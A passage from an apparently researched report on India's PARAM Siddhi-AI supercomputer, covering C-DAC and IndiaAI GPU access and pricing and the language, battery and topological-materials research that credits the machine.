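C-DAC has since tried something closer to the astronomers' proposal on a different machine. Its *Call For Proposal for Computing Time on PARAM Rudra HPC Facility* (2026) offered three months on a new 20 petaflop/s system in Bengaluru from 15 August 2026. Applicants had until mid-July to submit a full proposal, which C-DAC would judge mainly on scientific merit and how ready the software was. The call was mainly for adapting programs to run on more than 10,000 CPU cores or 50 GPU nodes, and C-DAC preferred people who already used Mission machines, so it was of little help to a group that had never had access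 to a supercomputer.

### A cheaper alternative from IndiaAI

Since 2025, researchers and start-ups have also been able to rent GPUs from private companies at rates subsidized by the IndiaAI Mission, a separate government programme with a budget of Rs 10,372 crore. According to the electronics ministry (MeitY, 2025), 19 companies responded to the programme's first invitation in August 2024, and ten passed the technical evaluation. Daily Excelsior's *GPUs will be available at Rs 67/hr on IndiaAI compute portal* reported a price of Rs 67 an hour when the minister opened the programme's online portal in March 2025.

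By March 2026 the programme had 38,231 GPUs, priced at about Rs 65 an hour each, according to the news agency IANS. That is more than a hundred times as many as PARAM Siddhi-AI has. At Rs 65, the 5,760 GPU-hours in the earlier example would cost Rs 3.7 lakh, about a third of a university's bill in 2021. The comparison is rough because Rs 65 is an average over many types of chip, most of them newer than the A100. Of the 190 projects approved by then, 78 came from government bodies, 76 from start-ups and small companies, and 36 from universities, researchers and students.

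The subsidy does not explain all of the difference. Press Information Bureau's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) lists the lowest bid for an 80 GB A100 as Rs 135.90 an hour on demand, or Rs 89.10 for a one-month rental. Even before the subsidy, both prices were below what C-DAC had charged seven months earlier for an A100 with half the memory. However, the lowest bid for the 40 GB model used in PARAM Siddhi-AI was Rs 3,176 for a set of eight, or Rs 397 per GPU. The release does not explain why the older version cost nearly three times as much.

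Sahdev (2026) objected to the programme in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, arguing that competition makes computing cheaper without government help, so public money should go to Indian-language data instead. C-DAC's own price cuts fit the claim about competition, but a start-up that needs GPUs this year cannot wait for prices to fall.

Official figures for the GPU time IndiaAI has granted are inconsistent. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) gives a total of 93.18 lakh (9.3 million) GPU-hours in August 2026, which IndiaAI's 38,231 GPUs could supply in about ten days. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* puts the subsidy allocated at Rs 1,326 crore, or over Rs 1,400 for each of those hours. If the 93.18 lakh were GPU-days, the subsidy would be about Rs 59 an hour, close to the Rs 50 difference between the average lowest bid of Rs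 115 and the price users pay. The government may therefore have given the wrong unit, but it has not corrected the figure.

Low prices have not attracted enough customers. *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (Business Standard, 2026) quotes a senior official as saying in October 2026 that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government therefore plans to let the companies sell time abroad at commercial rates. In the latest round, for 10,000 more GPUs, it will buy five years of time from the winning bidders and pass it on to users as they apply. The government will therefore bear the cost of idle GPUs, as it already does with a machine that C-DAC owns.

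## What was it meant for, and what was it used for?

The government announced PARAM Siddhi-AI as a machine for science, health and disaster forecasting. The published work easiest to trace to it is on Indian languages, which the announcement did not mention.

### The official aims

The Department of Science and Technology listed the machine's intended uses in November 2020. It expected faster simulations, medical imaging and genome sequencing to speed up research on COVID-19. The machine would also help develop software under the Mission, including a drug design platform and a flood forecasting system for cities such as Mumbai, Chennai and Patna. Two government weather institutes would test their forecasting programs on it. The list also included astrophysics, oil exploration, aircraft design and online courses.

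The National Supercomputing Mission's page for the machine focuses more on AI, proposing medical diagnosis, detecting crop infestations and fraud, advising farmers, surveillance and language processing. It also proposes using the machine to store India's large health and agriculture datasets within the country. The page is undated, and its table describes the 82-node system of 2023, so some of these aims may date from after 2020.

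Neither document sets a target, such as a number of projects in each field, so the aims can only be compared with what researchers later published.

### Finding translations among billions of sentences

The best-documented user is AI4Bharat, a research group at IIT Madras in Chennai that builds open language models. *IndicTrans2* (Gala, Chitale and colleagues, 2023) describes the group's translation model, the first to cover all 22 languages listed in India's constitution. Such a model learns from pairs of sentences that have the same meaning in two languages. Human translators wrote 644,000 pairs for the project, far fewer than a model of this size needs. The group used PARAM Siddhi-AI to find many more by searching separate texts for sentences that happen to match in meaning.

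A Hindi website might contain the sentence "aaj Pune mein baarish hogi" ("it will rain in Pune today"), and an unrelated English website might contain "Rain is expected in Pune today". To find such matches among 429 million English sentences, the group worked in five steps.

1. The group split its documents into sentences. It removed duplicates, offensive text, sentences in the wrong language, and any with fewer than four words or more than 40.
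2. LaBSE, a neural network from Google, turned each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, whatever their language.
3. FAISS, search software from Meta, compressed each English list to 64 one-byte numbers and grouped similar sentences into 100,000 clusters.
4. For each Indian-language sentence, FAISS found the 1,024 nearest clusters and looked for the best match inside them.
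5. The group recalculated the similarity of each match from the full lists. It kept the pair if the score was above 0.80, on a scale where 1 is the highest possible.

Comparing every Indian-language sentence with every English one would have taken more than 6 × 10^17 comparisons. Searching only the nearest clusters cut that to about 1%. Compression shrank the English lists from about 1.3 TB (at four bytes per number) to 27 GB, which would fit on a single 40 GB GPU. The second step suits a machine with many GPUs because each can process its own sentences without waiting for the others, but it makes little use of the fast network between the nodes.

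Mining produced 121 million pairs. The paper reports searching 2.1 billion Indian-language sentences, but its figures for individual languages add up to only 1.4 billion, and it does not explain the difference. The search matched about 21% of Assamese sentences but only 0.5% of Urdu ones. The group mined about four million more pairs from documents that already existed in several languages, such as government press releases and lectures. Together, the mined pairs made up more than half of the 230 million used for training.

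The quality of the pairs depends on how well LaBSE measures similarity. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.47 with human ratings (1 would be perfect agreement), compared with 0.31 for LASER, the alternative the group tested. For Odia, however, LaBSE's correlation was only 0.11, so many of the 2.8 million Odia pairs may be poor translations. Gala and colleagues used a more careful method for the multilingual documents, which measures how much better a match scores than its closest alternatives. They could not apply it to the main collection, partly because it needed too much memory for their infrastructure. They do not say whether this infrastructure was PARAM Siddhi-AI.

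Mining mainly helped 12 widely written languages. For most of the other ten, the web has too little text, so the group relied more on human translators and older collections.

The finished model has 1.1 billion parameters. It averaged 62.8 for translation into English and 48.6 for translation from English, on a 0-to-100 scale of how closely the output resembles a human translation. From English into Santali, one of the languages with the least data, it scored 33.4. Gala and colleagues found it about as good overall as commercial systems from Google and Microsoft. They credit PARAM Siddhi-AI with the mining, but not with training the model.

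### Text and speech

AI4Bharat also used the machine for a model that classifies text and finds answers in it. For *Towards Leaving No Indic Language Behind*, Doddapaneni, Aralikatte and colleagues (2022) collected 20.9 billion tokens in 24 languages and trained IndicBERT v2, which has 278 million parameters. To test it, they built IndicXTREME, a set of nine tasks covering 20 languages.

Versions of IndicBERT v2 beat earlier models on seven of the nine tasks. The largest gain was in picking a sentence's translation from a list, where the basic version was right 69.4% of the time, compared with 52.3% for MuRIL, a Google model for Indian languages. MuRIL was better at recognizing paraphrases and the names of people and places.

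C-DAC provided "compute time" for this project, but pretraining, in which the model learned from the whole collection, ran on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Google lent a system of 64 TPUs free of charge. Their combined peak was about 8 petaflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic, roughly the same as three of PARAM Siddhi-AI's 42 nodes. PARAM Siddhi-AI was therefore large enough for the job. Doddapaneni and colleagues do not explain why they used TPUs instead.

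PARAM Siddhi-AI may have been used to adapt and test several models on each task, or to translate the collection into English for one of the experiments. In that experiment, results got worse after the machine-translated text was added to the training data. Accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning fell from 62.7% to 53.8%.

In a third project, Bhogale, Sundaresan and colleagues (2023, *Vistaar*) gathered 10,736 hours of recordings in 12 languages and used them to adapt Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, to each language separately. They called the resulting models IndicWhisper. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

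| System | Average word error rate on seven Hindi tests |
|---|---|
| IndicWhisper | 13.6% |
| NVIDIA (large model) | 18.6% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.0% |
| IndicWav2Vec (an earlier AI4Bharat model) | 21.0% |
| Google | 23.9% |

IndicWhisper had the lowest error rate in 39 of 59 tests across 12 languages. The paper also claims that it had the lowest average in every language, but in the paper's Sanskrit results, IndicWhisper's error rate was 48.0% and IndicWav2Vec's was 40.2%.

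C-DAC gave AI4Bharat "multiple GPU nodes". Adapting Whisper was probably the project's largest computing job, so at least part of it likely ran on those nodes, although the group also paid for cloud computing with grants. OpenAI had already trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of speech, more than 60 times as much as the group added.

These projects do not show that PARAM Siddhi-AI replaced foreign computing. IndicBERT was pretrained on Google's hardware, and IndicWhisper started from a model OpenAI had already trained. PARAM Siddhi-AI was used for other parts of the work. Its size helped process a lot of data quickly, but each model could fit on a single GPU. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, training IndicTrans2, the largest of the three, needs about 18 GB before intermediate results, which is less than half of an A100's memory.

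### The language models in 2026

The test results are too old to show how these models compare with current ones. Gala and colleagues collected the commercial systems' translations in May 2023, and the OpenAI model they tested was GPT-3.5. General-purpose models have become much better since then, and many now translate Indian languages without a separate translation system.

The data has probably stayed more useful than the models. Developers can still train new systems on the sentence pairs and test them against the human translations, and AI4Bharat's licences allow commercial use. Small models also remain useful where computing power is limited. A compact 2 GB version of IndicTrans2, with 211 million parameters, scored on average less than one point below the full model.

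### Batteries and topological materials

Materials science was one of the intended uses of PARAM Siddhi-AI in 2020, and two studies in the field credit the machine. *Exploration of oxyfluoride frameworks as Na-ion cathodes* (Deb and Sai Gautam, 2024) looked for new cathode materials for sodium-ion batteries. Sodium is cheaper and more abundant than lithium, but its ions are larger and need a crystal with enough room to move through.

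Deb and Sai Gautam considered crystals containing oxygen, fluorine and one of seven metals. They used density functional theory, a method that estimates a material's energy from the behaviour of its electrons, to compare about 1,000 possible arrangements of atoms. They then calculated each material's voltage and whether it would be stable enough to make.

Sodium moved too slowly through all six promising compounds. An ion has to cross an energy barrier to get from one site to the next, and Deb and Sai Gautam wanted this barrier to be at most 1,000 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt). The lowest was 1,121 meV. When they stretched one titanium compound by 5% in every direction, its barrier fell from 1,709 to 636 meV. They assumed, without calculating it, that the other five would improve by the same proportion, so the case for those five is weaker. They recommend all six mainly for thin-film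 batteries or others that can keep the material stretched.

This study used no machine learning, only the kind of simulation that the Mission's other machines also run.

The second study did use machine learning. In *Elemental Frequency-Based Supervised Classification Approach for the Search of Novel Topological Materials*, Ralte, Kumar and Singh (2025) tried to predict from chemical formulas alone which materials are topological. Topological materials have unusual electronic states at their surfaces or edges that impurities do not easily destroy. The researchers counted how often each element occurs in known topological and ordinary materials, and used the counts to describe each material with three numbers.

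Their two classifiers were right 82% and 83% of the time. A program that always answered "ordinary" would be right about 68% of the time, because 68% of the 3,910 materials in the dataset were ordinary. The classifiers missed about 30% of the topological materials in the test.

The researchers then applied both classifiers to 1,613 two-element compounds. Both classified the same 22 as topological with high confidence. Density functional theory calculations supported this for the 19 that were not radioactive. But the researchers did not report the same calculations for compounds the classifiers rejected, so it is unclear how much better the classifiers did than a random choice.

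Ralte and colleagues credit no other machine, but they do not specify which steps ran on PARAM Siddhi-AI. A laptop can train a classifier on three numbers per material, so the supercomputer was probably more useful for the density functional theory calculations. Even this project may therefore have used it mainly for conventional simulation.

### Health, weather and data storage

There is much less evidence that the machine was used for health research, although health was prominent among the official aims. A search of PubMed, the main index of medical research, found no paper that mentions it. Medical researchers may still have used it, because a PubMed search covers titles and abstracts, and researchers usually thank a computing centre at the end of a paper. The timing was also poor for work on COVID-19. C-DAC issued its access rules in November 2021, about six months after the peak of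 India's deadliest wave, although some researchers may have had access earlier.

Weather forecasters needed PARAM Siddhi-AI less because they already had their own supercomputer, Pratyush, in Pune. The 2020 announcement mentioned only testing forecasting software on the new machine, not running daily forecasts.

Keeping Indian data in India matters most for confidential material such as medical records. AI4Bharat's projects are a poor test of that aim because they used mostly public text and recordings, and the group sent its text to Google's cloud for pretraining. The projects also needed little storage. Uncompressed, the 10,736 hours of speech would take up about 1.2 TB, or roughly 0.01% of the machine's shared storage.

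### Why acknowledgements are incomplete evidence

An acknowledgement shows that a research group had access to a machine, but rarely how much time the group used or for which calculations. None of the acknowledgements here lists GPU-hours. Most of the groups also had other computers or money to rent them.

The acknowledgement in *IndicMT Eval* may not describe the work in that paper. Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2022) thank C-DAC for the use of the machine to mine sentence pairs, in almost the same words as the IndicTrans2 paper, but their study, another AI4Bharat project, describes no mining. Language experts marked the errors in 7,000 machine translations, and the researchers checked which automatic scores agreed best with the experts. The group probably used the same acknowledgement for several related projects.

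| Work | Credited use of PARAM Siddhi-AI | Other computing credited |
|---|---|---|
| Gala and colleagues | Mining sentence pairs | Computing paid for by grants |
| Doddapaneni and colleagues | Compute time | Google TPUs |
| Bhogale and colleagues | Multiple GPU nodes | Cloud computing paid for by grants |
| Sai and colleagues | Mining sentence pairs | Computing paid for by grants |
| Deb and Sai Gautam | Computing resources | Machines in India, Japan and Germany |
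| Ralte and colleagues | Computing resources | None |

Counting acknowledgements can also miss users. The machine appears as "Param Siddhi" in all four AI4Bharat papers, so a search for its exact name, "PARAM Siddhi-AI", would not find them. Since the 2023 merger, some researchers may have thanked AIRAWAT instead. Companies often publish nothing about their work.

### Who else used it?

C-DAC planned to give start-ups 20% of the machine's time, but none of these papers names a start-up that used it. The four start-ups that Gala and colleagues thank, including Desicrew and Keypoint Technologies, helped with human translation.

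Usage records would be better evidence than papers. C-DAC appears to have compiled some, since the National Supercomputing Mission's page for the machine refers to a "PARAM Siddhi-AI Usage Report". They may resemble the records for PARAM Utkarsh, a different C-DAC machine in Bengaluru. C-DAC's *Current CPU Usage* counts 224 users of that machine, of which 153 were internal, 56 were external, and 15 were start-ups or other small companies, and it names some of the companies, such as BCD Analytics Hub.

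The same page gives PARAM Utkarsh's daily workload for 22 to 28 December 2023, when jobs occupied between 27% and 84% of the machine, with an average of 49%. One holiday week is weak evidence of that machine's use over a whole year, and no evidence of PARAM Siddhi-AI's use. Similar records for PARAM Siddhi-AI, with GPU-hours for each type of user, would show how much of their planned 20% the start-ups received.
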